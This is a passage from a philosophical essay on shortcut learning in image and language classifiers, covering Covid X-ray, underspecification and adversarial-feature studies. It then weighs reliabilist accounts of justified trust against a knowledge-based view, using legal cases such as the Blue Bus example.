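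They then trained a second kind of network to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. It made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect, but it also changed side markers and the brightness of the borders. The original classifiers usually assigned the altered images to the opposite class. This is limited evidence that the classifiers used the wrong features, because the network changed lungs and markers together and the result does not separate their effects.

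The most direct evidence came from editing images by hand. In one pair, the researchers swapped the side markers of a positive and a negative X-ray. The classifier's odds of Covid rose from about 1:1,000,000 to almost even for the negative image and fell from about 22,000:1 to about 79:1 for the positive one. In another negative image, moving the patient's shoulders to the top corners raised the odds from about 1:76,000 to about 1:118. Swapping or pasting random patches of the same size had much smaller effects, so the markers and shoulders clearly influenced the output. Other features did too, since none of these edits changed which answer the classifier rated more probable.

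Testing a classifier at another hospital can miss a shortcut that also works there. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to recognise a patient's sex, or the direction in which the X-rays had passed, and these networks scored at least 0.949 on both datasets. If more men than women had Covid in both places, a Covid classifier could have used sex to raise its score in both. The researchers conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from genuine signs of Covid. I am more cautious, because a loss of AUC does not measure a share of the features used, and showing that a network could use a patient's sex does not establish that it did. Still, the edits leave little doubt that shortcuts mattered a great deal.

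### Unusual poses and random seeds

*Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018) provided early evidence from outside medicine. It tested Inception-v3, a network that had correctly labelled 77% of the test images in ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories. The researchers used computer-generated images of 30 detailed 3D models, 20 of them vehicles such as school buses and the rest street objects such as traffic lights. When the images showed the objects from common viewpoints, the network labelled 83% of them correctly. When the researchers placed and rotated the objects at random, the median accuracy per object fell to 3.09%, the source of the often quoted figure of 97% of poses misclassified.

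Together, the 30 objects received 990 of the 1,000 possible labels. Turning a correctly classified object by about ten degrees could cause a mistake, and two other networks trained on ImageNet also misclassified over 99% of the poses that Inception-v3 got wrong.

The 97% is a share of possible poses, including ones drivers seldom see, such as an upside-down school bus. Many random poses also put the object far from the camera, where the network did worse. So the figure doesn't estimate how often the network would fail on a road, and it doesn't mean that 97% of its correct answers were lucky.

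A classifier can fail on unfamiliar views of an object without having used the wrong features. The front view of a school bus is an effect of its being a school bus, so a classifier that knows only that view still responds to a genuine effect of its target. Alcorn and colleagues found that the network they tested did far better on ball-like objects, which look much the same from every side. This suggests that it had learned how things look from familiar angles and little about their shape. Its outputs on familiar views could be causally grounded even if it fails on unfamiliar ones. A large drop in accuracy after a distribution shift is therefore evidence of narrow learning, and a shortcut is only one possible reason for it.

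In the earlier example of the sign and the mark, training favoured the mark because the mark predicted the disease better. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) studied a different problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. In their problem, a better rule would score just as well on the test, but nothing in training selects for it. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many classifiers that do equally well on a held-out test. If these classifiers work differently, the one a developer gets depends on arbitrary details such as the random seed, which is the number a computer uses to generate a network's starting values and other random choices.

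"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" (D'Amour et al., 2020) describes an experiment with 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image network, trained on ImageNet that differed only in their random seed. Accuracy on the ordinary test averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the test images, accuracy averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary test barely predicted its score on the pixelated one.

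A classifier for diabetic eye disease behaved similarly. Ten versions that differed only in their random seed gave similar results on photographs from the types of camera used in training, but their scores varied more on a new type. Two of the ten had similar confidence levels for the familiar cameras and quite different ones for the new camera. A classifier of skin conditions showed a similar but weaker effect on one skin type, which the researchers describe as an exploratory result.

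The largest differences were in language. D'Amour and colleagues trained the language model BERT five times from different seeds, then trained each version 20 times to decide which person a pronoun refers to. All 100 classifiers were between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate. The researchers then gave the classifiers sentences in which grammar and context determine the answer but a stereotype might interfere, for example by linking "she" to the nurse and "he" to the mechanic. The correlation between a classifier's preference for one pronoun and the real share of women in each occupation was 0.51 in some classifiers and only 0.26 in others. Accuracy was barely related to how much a classifier relied on gender, so classifiers did not need to rely on it to do well.

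Every copy of ResNet-50 lost over half of its accuracy on pixelated images, and the seed made a difference of only a few points. I think underspecification therefore explains the pronoun results better than the pixelation results. It does show that two classifiers with the same score may not be interchangeable.

### Tests of vision-language models

Many current systems are vision-language models, which accept images and text together and answer questions in words. They learn from far more data than these older networks, but researchers have found shortcuts in them as well.

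*Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested leading models of early 2025 on edited pictures of familiar things, such as an Adidas logo with four stripes or a dog with five legs. When asked to count the stripes or legs, the models usually gave the number that is normally correct, and their accuracy averaged about 17% across seven kinds of picture. Removing the background raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points, so the surroundings had helped to trigger the usual answer. In a test using only photographs of ordinary dogs, the models would have appeared able to count legs, because the usual answer would have been right.

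In *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), Gu, Fu and colleagues tested six leading AI models on six medical benchmarks that combine images with text. When they removed the images, the models often still chose the correct answer. On questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, GPT-5's accuracy fell only from about 81% to about 68%. Some of the remaining accuracy is legitimate, because a patient's age and symptoms are evidence about her disease. But a high score on such a benchmark is poor evidence that a model can read medical images.

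Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) deliberately chose an absurd task, training networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients ate refried beans or drank beer. The networks scored AUCs of 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer. Eating beans has no plausible visible effect on the knee, so the networks more likely recognised things like the patient's sex or the clinic, which correlate with diet.

Newer vision-language models have superseded all the ones in these tests and may well do better on the same pictures. The test designs will still be useful when the scores are out of date, because each test removes or reverses the evidence that the answer should depend on and checks whether the answer changes.

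### When test accuracy carries over

There is also a good deal of contrary evidence. Recht and colleagues (2019) collected new test images for ImageNet by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the classifiers that did best on the old images generally also did best on the new ones. If years of competition on one test set had mainly selected classifiers that fit its quirks, the best classifiers should have lost their advantage on the new images.

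Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found the same pattern much more widely. They compared many classifiers on an original population and a shifted one, for tasks that included identifying wild animals in photographs from new cameras and classifying land use in satellite images from later years. They rescaled each accuracy with Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which spreads out scores near 0% and 100%. The classifiers then fell close to a straight line:

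Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ a · Φ⁻¹(original accuracy) + b

The constants a and b depend on the shift. Networks of different types, trained for different lengths of time on different amounts of data, lay near the same line. So for these shifts, a developer who improves accuracy on the original test can expect better accuracy on the shifted population without examining which features the classifier uses. Vandenburgh allows that training for accuracy may sometimes lead a model to depend on the right features.

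This is compatible with underspecification, and the results of D'Amour and colleagues show both patterns. They also tested Big Transfer (BiT), a larger network first trained on far more images. It scored 86.2% on ImageNet, about ten points more than ResNet-50. On pixelated images it scored 55.5%, compared with 19.7% for ResNet-50, and on ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual settings and positions, it scored 52.0%, compared with 25.9%. A ten-point difference on ImageNet went with large improvements on the other tests, but among copies of one network, whose ImageNet scores differ by about a tenth of a point, the ImageNet score predicts little about performance on those tests.

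Miller and colleagues themselves found that the relationship was much weaker for some artificial corruptions of images and for tissue slides from different hospitals. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney and colleagues (2022) found cases where classifiers that did better on the original population did worse on the shifted one. They argue that earlier studies missed these cases because those studies compared too narrow a selection of models.

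The objection I find most persuasive comes from *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen et al., 2025), which argues that many popular benchmarks don't include a shift that would lower the accuracy of classifiers that use a shortcut. If the shortcut still works in the second population, the classifiers that use it best will score highest in both. We would then expect the scores to fall on a straight line, so the line isn't evidence that the classifiers avoid shortcuts. In the pneumonia experiment, by contrast, scores in Indiana fell as scores at the original hospitals rose.

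BiT's results suggest that more training data can help, although BiT is also a bigger network. Its results still depended on the seed. On images with very low contrast, its copies varied more than those of ResNet-50, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points against 0.8. A larger dataset alone also cannot remove a correlation that every image shares. Another 100,000 X-rays from the NIH and GitHub-COVID would carry the same difference between sources and would only make it easier to learn.

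New data help when they include cases in which the shortcut appears without the target, or the target without the shortcut. Fang and colleagues (2022) similarly attributed the robustness of CLIP, a model that learned from images and captions on the web, mainly to the diversity of its training images. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, Janizek reported that an audit of hundreds of Covid models found a sizeable difference from better data but little from the network's design. He and DeGrave recommend that every hospital in a study supply both positive and negative images.

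More varied training data also has limits. Alcorn and colleagues expanded the network's training data with images of their 30 objects in the poses that had fooled it. The network did not become much better at recognising other objects of the same kinds in strange poses, apparently because what it had learned applied mainly to those particular 3D models.

### Whether the features are wrong

Side markers are clearly the wrong features to use, but other features are harder to judge. D'Amour and colleagues discuss a model that predicts kidney injury from hospital records, which include blood test results and the times of the tests. The results reflect the patient's body, but the times may reflect either the night staff's schedule or a nurse's correct suspicion that something was wrong. Grote and colleagues observe that outside the standard examples, it can be hard to tell whether relying on a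 correlation threatens robustness or supports it.

A patient's sex is a similar case. If men are more likely to have a disease, a doctor may reasonably take that into account, and so may a classifier. But the doctor already knows her patient's sex, so if she treats the classifier's output as new evidence from the lungs, she will count the patient's sex twice.

Some predictive features are invisible to people. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, often imperceptibly, to make a classifier give the wrong answer. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) argued that these alterations often contain real information about the category, whereas many researchers had regarded adversarial examples as meaningless glitches.

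They define a feature as any function f that assigns a number to an image, scaled so that its average is 0 and its variance is 1. With two categories, written y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

E[ y · f(x) ] > 0

which means that the feature tends to have the same sign as the category. It is robustly useful if this remains true when an adversary makes the worst permitted small change δ to each image:

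E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

A non-robust feature predicts the category in ordinary images, but a tiny alteration to the image can reverse what it predicts.

Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. They altered each training image very slightly so that an existing classifier would assign it to the next category on the list, then changed the label to match. A picture of an aeroplane, for example, now had the label "car" but still looked like an aeroplane to any person. They trained a new classifier only on these apparently mislabelled images and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

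A classifier that had learned the visible features would call the aeroplanes in the test "cars" and would be wrong nearly every time. The new classifier was right 43.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. It could only have learned this from the faint alterations in the training photographs, and because the test photographs were unaltered, the same faint patterns must occur in ordinary photographs. When the new labels were random, which made visible features useless in training but not misleading, accuracy was 63.3%, compared with about 95% for a classifier trained normally.

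The experiment shows that such features exist and that networks can learn them, but not that every adversarial example depends on them. In a published reply, Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a new classifier could learn nothing useful about the categories.

A classifier is not necessarily wrong to use these features just because they are unfamiliar to people. Bees, for example, find flowers using ultraviolet light, which people can't see. The philosopher Cameron Buckner argues in *Understanding Adversarial Examples Requires a Theory of Artefacts for Deep Learning* (2020) that the experiment is consistent with two explanations. The patterns may be real regularities in the world that human senses and concepts miss, in which case science could learn from them. Or they may be artefacts of how the network or the instruments process images. He thinks we need a principled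 way to tell these apart, and that people's inability to recognise a feature does not show which kind it is.

Even an artefact can be informative. A lens flare is not part of the scene, but a person who understands lenses can use it to work out where the sun was. Once scientists know how such effects arise, they learn to exploit them and can tell when the inference will fail. We rarely understand a network's features this well.

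Causal grounding provides part of the test that Buckner wants. If a faint texture appears in photographs of cats because of the way light falls on fur, the cat causes the texture, and a classifier that responds to it is grounded, however strange the texture looks to us. If the texture appears because many of the cat photographs passed through the same compression software, it is a shortcut. The experiment can't distinguish these cases because its training and test images came from the same collection. Testing on new photographs from different cameras would be more informative, as would replacing the cat while keeping the camera and software the same.

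### Finding out what a classifier uses

None of these studies measures how often accurate classifiers lack causal grounding. DeGrave and colleagues chose Covid classifiers because they suspected the data, and Alcorn and colleagues searched for poses that would cause mistakes. D'Amour and colleagues found some sign of underspecification in every application they examined, but they did not choose those applications at random. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that accurate classifiers often lack causal grounding when developers take positive and negative examples from different sources, and that the gap between accuracy and grounding can be large even when the score on a held-out test is nearly perfect.

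D'Amour and colleagues describe several tests that can reveal when a classifier uses the wrong features. A developer can compare accuracy across subgroups, measure it on a deliberately shifted population, or change one thing in an input and check whether the output changes as it should. The marker swap in the Covid study was a test of the last kind. It identified a specific feature, which the drop in AUC between datasets could not do. However, somebody has to think of the marker before they can test it, and saliency maps can only suggest where to look.

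Developers can also check the data for shortcuts before training their own classifier. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes "detectives", classifiers that respond to a single property of an image, such as its sharpness. If a sharpness detective can separate positive from negative X-rays in a dataset, other classifiers could use sharpness as a shortcut there. Tests with these detectives revealed sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a widely used public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but none in three datasets curated by medical professionals. The method can miss shortcuts based on properties it doesn't test, and finding a shortcut does not prove that a particular classifier uses it.

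A developer can compare copies of a classifier without suspecting a particular feature or having correct labels. Pairs of D'Amour and colleagues' ResNet-50 networks disagreed on 25% of ordinary ImageNet photographs and on 51% of ObjectNet photographs from the same categories. Disagreement on that scale is a sign that the training data did not determine how to classify the new images. Copies that agree may still use the wrong features, because copies trained on the same X-rays can all learn to rely on the same side markers.

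## The case that reliable performance is enough

Shortcuts would be only a practical nuisance if a belief were justified whenever it came from a process that usually gets things right. The philosopher Alvin Goldman defended a view of this kind, process reliabilism, in *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979). He argued that justification, which distinguishes a well-founded belief from a lucky guess, depends on how the belief came about, whereas many philosophers had looked for it in the reasons a person could give. On his view, good eyesight in daylight justifies beliefs because it tends to produce true ones, unlike wishful thinking. The believer needn't know that the process is reliable or how it works, just as people could see well before anyone understood the retina.

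Applied to machines, the view gives a short argument:

1. A belief is justified if a reliable process produced it.
2. People can measure how reliable a classifier is without knowing how it reaches its outputs.
3. So people can be justified in believing a classifier's outputs without knowing how it reaches them.

Trusting a classifier because it performs reliably has an obvious attraction when nobody can follow its calculation. Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of science who worked on computer simulation, called a process epistemically opaque to a person if they don't know everything about it that is relevant to whether they should believe the result. By that definition, a network with seven million parameters is opaque to everyone. In 2004 Humphreys concluded that people would have to stop insisting on transparency in computational science.

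Premise 2 holds only under the conditions on held-out tests described earlier. It also assumes that a classifier has a single reliability to measure, but the figure depends on which kind of process one takes the classifier to be (the generality problem). The conclusion allows people to believe a classifier without knowing how it works, but not necessarily to believe one that works in the wrong way. Premise 1, taken literally, allows both. If metal tokens make a classifier right 95% of the time in some population, then by that premise a doctor there is justified in believing its outputs.

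### What computational reliabilists ask for

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek adapted Goldman's view to computer simulations in *Grounds for Trust* (2018). On their view, called computational reliabilism, a belief is justified if it results from a reliable computational process. Unlike Goldman, they also require the believer to have reasons for thinking the process reliable, as Schmidt and Blatt point out in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* (2026). Durán and Formanek list four sources of such reasons. Verification and validation check that the program computes what its makers intended and that the results match the world. Robustness analysis checks that the results survive changes in the model's assumptions. The other two sources are expert knowledge and a history of successful and failed implementations.

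In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán (2026) extends the account to machine learning and sorts the evidence, which he calls reliability indicators, into technical performance, scientific practice and social assessment.

Technical performance covers a system's accuracy and error rates, how it handles data, and how well it works when the setting changes. For the pneumonia classifier, it would include the lower score in Indiana as well as the score at the original hospitals, so a doctor would learn where the classifier had done well. It also includes past failures, and Durán cites Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose inadequately tested software gave patients radiation overdoses.

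Scientific practice covers what the builders took from existing knowledge, such as concepts, theories and causal structures, and the expertise of the people who chose it. For example, radiologists might decide which findings count as pneumonia and insist that every hospital supply images of both sick and healthy patients. A doctor would then have reason to think that "pneumonia" on the screen means what she means by it, and that nothing in the images except the disease gave an obvious clue to the label.

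Durán's main example is BenevolentAI, a system that searches a graph of causal relationships among diseases, genes and drugs. Researchers used it to identify baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a treatment for Covid-19. He thinks its outputs are better justified than those of an imaginary twin that only analyses data. A neural network trained on X-rays looks more like the twin, because nobody writes the causes of pneumonia into it.

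In social assessment, other people try to replicate the outputs, run clinical trials and argue about whether the outputs fit with what is already known. Doctors objected, for example, that baricitinib could expose patients with weak immune systems to other infections. Durán also discusses a model by Caruana and colleagues (2015) that predicted the risk to pneumonia patients. It rated patients with asthma as low-risk, which was statistically accurate, most likely because hospitals gave these patients more intensive care. A doctor who sent them home because of the prediction would have removed the care that made it accurate. Another test on the same hospital records wouldn't have exposed the problem, but doctors who knew how hospitals treat asthma could see it.

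So computational reliabilists ask for much more than a test score. Durán calls good technical performance necessary but not sufficient, and his example is the network described earlier that sorts photographs of faces into criminals and non-criminals. Wu and Zhang, who built it, checked it by retraining it on the same photographs with random labels. Accuracy fell from about 95% to 48%, so the network had not simply found a pattern where there was none. But the check can't show that the original pattern was in the faces, because randomizing the labels breaks their link to any shortcut in the photographs as thoroughly as their link to a person's features.

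Durán objects that nothing connects the network's categories to research on crime, and that nobody is justified in believing its outputs, however accurate it is. This is hard to reconcile with reliabilism. If the indicators are only evidence that a system's outputs are usually true, a large enough test on the right population would make the other indicators unnecessary, and the outputs for new photographs from that population would be justified. If the indicators matter in their own right, Durán has added a condition to reliability, and performance is not enough. He also suspects that the network would do worse on a larger and more varied set of faces, but that is an ordinary worry about distribution shift.

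His verdict on the faces makes most sense if the indicators matter in their own right. Causal structures are among them, so his account already treats something like causal grounding as one consideration among many. But he offers no rule for weighing it against a high score, and he acknowledges that he has no complete answer to how the indicators should be ranked or what to do when they conflict.

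### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the ethicist Alex John London argued that much medical knowledge is similarly "atheoretic, associationist, and opaque". Doctors rely on many drugs without a theory of how they work, because randomised trials have shown that they are effective. If such evidence is enough for drugs, it is hard to see why diagnostic software should have to meet a higher standard.

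The comparison is a good one, but a drug trial and a held-out test are different kinds of study. In a randomised trial, researchers assign the drug by lot, so who gets it doesn't depend on age, income or general health. If the treated patients recover more often, and the trial is large enough to rule out chance, the drug made the difference. In the notation introduced earlier, the trial estimates P(recovery | do(drug)). In a held-out test, researchers only observe how often the outputs match the labels. This is like a survey which finds that people who take a certain pill tend to recover, which may be because healthier people take the pill.

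A doctor who prescribes a drug with an unknown mechanism therefore still has good evidence that it causes recovery, and lacks only an account of how it does so. London's comparison supports relying on classifiers that nobody understands, but it does not support relying on one whose outputs have no suitable causal connection with the disease.

Researchers can run trials on classifiers too. Ratti and Zuchowski, in *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?*, describe the MASAI breast-screening trial, which randomly assigned 80,033 women to have their scans read either by two people or by one person and an AI system. Interim results published in 2023 showed that using the AI system significantly reduced workload, with similar rates of cancer detection. The researchers intervened on how clinics read the scans, but not on who had cancer. Their result is evidence about the effects of using the system,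 but does not show which features of a scan the system responds to.

Even so, a trial like this would expose many shortcuts. Suppose Mount Sinai randomly gave half its doctors a classifier that relies on the metal token. Every image there carries the same token, so the outputs would not help those doctors identify which patients were sick. A classifier that detected chest tubes would give them only information they already had. Both classifiers would do well on a held-out test with the right mixture of images.

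Ratti and Zuchowski think London's comparison works best as a source of research strategies. They point out that the opacity of drugs doesn't imply that trials can establish their effects, so the inference fails for classifiers too. They want to copy how drug developers find the conditions under which a molecule helps, such as the dose, the timing and the kind of patient. The equivalent for a pneumonia classifier would be a record of where its images came from, how its makers balanced missed cases against false alarms, and whether they meant it to inform a doctor's decision or replace it. A hospital in Indiana could then check how far its own circumstances differ from those recorded.

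But the record would omit the token, since it would list only conditions that somebody thought to write down. Ratti and Zuchowski also recommend using tools like saliency maps to catch shortcuts, so even their reliabilist account gives developers some reason to find out what a classifier responds to.

### Who has to know that a classifier is reliable

Schmidt and Blatt accept much of computational reliabilism but think it describes the wrong process. The process that produces a doctor's belief includes both the classifier and how she uses its output. Their example is a rescue robot whose screen labels an object "door, 100%". A novice may take this as certain, while someone who knows the software's limits will look again. Whether the process is reliable can therefore depend on the user, even when the output is the same.

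When a disease is rare, most of an accurate classifier's positive outputs can be false alarms, because healthy patients far outnumber sick ones. A doctor who believes every positive output will then often be wrong. She may be wrong much less often if she treats a positive output as a reason to order another test.

Schmidt and Blatt add that how reliable a process must be depends on what is at stake. They use a familiar philosophical example in which you drive past your bank on a Friday, see a long queue and decide to make your deposit on Saturday, when you remember the bank being open. It seems fair to say that you know it will be open if the only risk is a small fine, but it seems you ought to check first if missing the deposit would be a disaster. Philosophers disagree about whether the stakes change what you know or only what you should do. Either way, an error rate that is acceptable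 for deciding which X-rays a radiologist reads first may be unacceptable for deciding which patients to send home.

Finally, Schmidt and Blatt argue that responsible users need reasons that are available to them. A police officer using the robot's radiation map has to know, for instance, that its designers built it for radiation from solid objects and that it may mislead in a contaminated laboratory. Most users can't examine the software, so Schmidt and Blatt propose that independent certifiers examine it for them. The certifiers would need a description of the main components, the design choices and the problems the developers foresaw.

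Goldman could reply that this confuses being justified with being able to show that one is. The distinction is sound, but it doesn't help a doctor deciding whether to rely on a classifier, because she can't act on a fact about its reliability that she has no access to.

None of this requires causal grounding. A certifier could set a high accuracy threshold, approve a classifier that reads tokens for a population in which it had tested well, and explain its limits to every user. Grounding would matter if the certifier had to vouch for the classifier at hospitals where nobody had tested it.

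Computational reliabilists look mostly outside the algorithm for their evidence. Alvarado (2024) raises a related objection in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, where he holds that an artefact's internal features are essential to its reliability. He also questions how the merits of the practices around a system could carry over to its results. For example, a thermometer can come from a well-run factory and still be useless because its tube leaks.

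Reliabilists can agree that internal features make a thermometer reliable while denying that its users must know about them. Putting the thermometer in melting ice and boiling water tests all those features at once. A held-out test does the same for a classifier, as long as the classifier is used on the population the test data came from.

Alvarado's worry about errors is harder to answer, since a test that finds 5% of outputs wrong doesn't explain why they are wrong. Schmidt and Blatt agree with him that anticipating errors requires some knowledge of how the system works. But people can understand how a classifier works even if it isn't grounded. A hospital could publish a ten-line program that reads the token, and its users would completely understand both the program and its mistakes.

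### Rare and strange errors

Humphreys came to think that reliabilism was the wrong theory for neural networks. In a 2020 talk, he argued that a single error can be so bad that people should stop regarding a system as reliable, even if the error hardly changes its success rate. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán 2025) illustrates this with the Ariane 5 rocket, which was lost about 37 seconds after launch. Software reused from Ariane 4, where it had worked, could not convert a 64-bit number for the rocket's horizontal velocity into a 16-bit one because the number was too large. The rocket went off course and destroyed itself.

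Humphreys also imagined a man called Roger who looks at pictures and says which ones show cubes. Roger is nearly always right, but he occasionally calls a cube a hippopotamus. Most people would begin to doubt that he ever knew what a cube was.

These examples are worrying for different reasons. The rocket's error was a common kind of programming mistake with terrible consequences, and a reliabilist can account for that by giving harmful errors more weight, as the owner of a fire alarm does. Roger's error was harmless, but it is worrying because it suggests that he had not been recognising cubes even when he was right.

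Durán replies that people should find out why a bad error happened before they give up on the system. If the cause was a random malfunction, they can still regard the system as reliable. He proposes testing for this by running the algorithm again in similar conditions, since an error that recurs is very unlikely to be random.

If circumstances have changed, as when people began wearing masks in front of facial recognition cameras, users should suspend judgement until the old conditions return or someone adapts the software. If users trusted the system on poor grounds, they should adopt better ones as soon as these become available and give up any beliefs the new grounds don't support. Sometimes an error comes from something everyone overlooked. For example, NarxCare, an American system that scores patients' risk of misusing opioids, wrongly flagged a woman because her pets' prescriptions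 were in her name. Durán would let the relevant experts overrule an output like this and continue to trust the system in other cases.

The check for bad luck is of little use for learned classifiers. A trained network normally gives the same output for the same image, so nearly all its mistakes would recur and count as systematic. The other remedies are sensible, but people can apply them only after they have noticed an error and worked out what went wrong. For a classifier, that usually means finding out which features it responded to, so repairing one raises causal questions again.

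Humphreys's objection doesn't show that a reliable system has to be grounded. Ariane 5's software was grounded, since the number it failed on came from the rocket's velocity. The failure occurred because that number was outside the range the software could handle.

Machines do make mistakes like Roger's. In an example published in 2014, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues imperceptibly altered a picture of a panda, and a network labelled it "gibbon" with 99% confidence. Some philosophers call it a "strange error" when a change that people can't see, or would think irrelevant, leads to an answer they would find absurd. A classifier that chooses among hundreds of neurological diagnoses can give many more absurd answers than one that only answers "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia".

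Suppose such a network makes 10 errors in 1,000 cases and a specialist makes 50. The network is more accurate, but a doctor knows roughly how her colleagues go wrong and can watch for it, while she may have no idea what the network's errors will look like.

Humphreys suggested a stricter standard, under which a system is reliable only if every output is within some fixed distance of the truth, as people judge similarity. No test can confirm that a classifier meets this standard. If 10,000 test cases contain no strange errors, we can be 95% confident only that the rate of such errors is below about 0.03%, because at that rate there is still a 5% chance of seeing none. A health service that reads a million images a year could therefore have about 300 strange errors a year, consistent with that result. The standard might also rule out a classifier that makes fewer mistakes overall than one it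 accepts.

Strange errors are a good reason not to compare people and machines by error rates alone. They are weaker evidence that a classifier lacks causal grounding, because a grounded classifier may still rely on features too faint for people to see, and a tiny alteration can disrupt those features.

### Instruments and experts

People rely on many things they can't check for themselves. In *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, Duede (2022) asks whether the usual grounds for this reliance extend to deep learning, the training of networks with many layers. He argues that a track record is not enough by itself. D'Amour and colleagues found that networks with equal test scores can behave differently in use. Unusual cases may also be too varied for any test set to cover, yet common enough in total to matter.

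Reliabilists can deny that trust in an expert must rest on reasons somebody can examine. A radiologist who recognises pneumonia at a glance may be unable to explain how she does it, and her colleagues can still trust her because she is usually right. Under the standard reliabilists reject, a physicist may accept a theorem on the word of a well-regarded mathematician only because a proof exists and other mathematicians have checked it. A network does not meet that standard, because nobody can check its reasons, if it has any, and a saliency map only lets people guess at them.

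Duede separates instruments that carry out a theory, such as computer simulations, from those that exploit a physical process. To rely on a simulation, scientists need to know the principles behind its procedure and when they apply, and nobody can state such principles for a typical deep network. Physical instruments require less understanding. In a Geiger counter, radiation knocks an electron loose in a gas, that electron frees others in a cascade, and the device detects the resulting charge. Users need good reason to believe that some process of this sort connects the reading to what they want to measure, but they don't need to know what the process is. Astronomers used telescopes before they had an adequate theory of lenses, and alchemists used litmus centuries before anyone had the concept of pH.

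Duede argues that a network is not a physical instrument because its output is a mathematical function of its input and is not produced by a direct causal connection with the world. This seems hasty for an X-ray classifier. X-rays pass through the patient and strike a detector, which turns them into the numbers from which the network calculates its output. A digital thermometer, which is a physical instrument, also calculates its reading. The scanner and the network together form an instrument, and one can ask whether its reading depends on the patient's lungs or on the token.

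That is the question of causal grounding, and Duede's standard for physical instruments raises it more directly than the other objections in this section. A token reader fails the standard however well it scores, while a network that responds to opacities can meet it even if nobody understands the network. Duede himself believes scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning, though on grounds philosophers have yet to work out, and he sees promise in experiments on the networks themselves.

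A reliabilist can answer that people want a thermometer to be causally connected to the temperature only because the connection makes its readings likely to stay correct. Even without such a connection, a large test on a stable population gives the same assurance about a classifier's next output. This is a good answer about whether believing that one output is justified, although Vandenburgh argues that the belief would still fall short of knowledge. But reliabilists who give this answer can't cite drugs and telescopes as precedents for trusting an ungrounded classifier, because in both cases people had evidence of a causal connection long before they could explain it.

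## The argument that trust requires knowledge

Reliabilism is an account of justified belief, and a person can have a justified, true belief without knowing the thing she believes. Vandenburgh builds his objection on this gap. He grants that a doctor may be justified in believing the outputs of an accurate classifier, but he thinks trust requires more:

1. To trust a classifier is to treat its output as sufficient for belief.
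2. It is appropriate to believe something only if one is in a position to know it.
3. Knowledge requires being right for the right reason, one that is suitably connected to the truth.
4. A classifier that relies on a shortcut is not right for the right reason, however often it is right.
5. So it is not appropriate to trust a classifier that relies on a shortcut, even a very reliable one.

"Trust" has a narrower meaning in premise 1 than in everyday use. The argument applies to a doctor who sees "pneumonia" on the screen and simply accepts that the patient has it. A doctor who weighs the output against the patient's fever and cough, and then makes up her own mind, isn't trusting the classifier in this sense.

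Premise 2 is the knowledge norm of belief, which Timothy Williamson and other philosophers defend. Vandenburgh connects it with two similar ideas, that people must know the answer to a question before they may stop looking into it and before they may act on the answer. People do criticise each other for acting without knowledge. If a doctor sends a patient home and he collapses, somebody will ask whether she knew he was well or only thought it likely.

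Premise 3 comes out of a debate that Edmund Gettier started in 1963 with examples of justified, true beliefs that don't seem to be knowledge. Bertrand Russell had a simpler example. A clock has stopped at 8:14, and someone with no reason to doubt it happens to look at it at 8:14. Her belief about the time is true, and it is justified because clocks are usually right. But she doesn't know the time, because the position of the hands doesn't depend on it.

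The stopped clock gives premise 4 only limited support. As Vandenburgh points out, reading clocks is a good method, and the woman was unlucky to use a stopped one, whereas the method of a classifier that reads metal tokens itself depends on luck. A reliabilist will also notice that a stopped clock is right only twice a day, while the token reader might be right 95% of the time. Perhaps we deny that the woman knows the time only because the clock is unreliable. Premise 4 needs an example of a method that is usually right and still doesn't provide knowledge, and philosophers have found some in the law.

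### Buses, taxis and lottery tickets

In 1941 a bus in Winthrop, Massachusetts forced a driver into a parked car and didn't stop. She couldn't say whose bus it was, but only one company ran a line on that street, so the bus was probably theirs. She sued the company and lost, then lost again on appeal, even though American civil courts are supposed to find for the plaintiff if her claim is more likely true than false.

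*Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) discusses the Blue Bus case, in which a bus causes harm in an area where the Blue Bus company owns 70% of the buses. A court would normally refuse to hold the company liable on that evidence. Yet it would accept a witness who recognised the bus as a Blue Bus, even if such witnesses are right only 70% of the time. The risk of a mistaken verdict is the same in both cases, so reliability can't explain why the court treats them differently.

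Raising the odds of being right doesn't produce knowledge either. If you hold one of a million lottery tickets and the draw has taken place, you don't know that your ticket has lost, though it almost certainly has. If you then read in a newspaper that another number won, you do know, even though newspapers sometimes make mistakes. Enoch and colleagues set the figures so that the chance that your ticket won is one in a million in both cases. If these judgements are right, no held-out test score, however high, is enough by itself to turn a classifier's outputs into knowledge.

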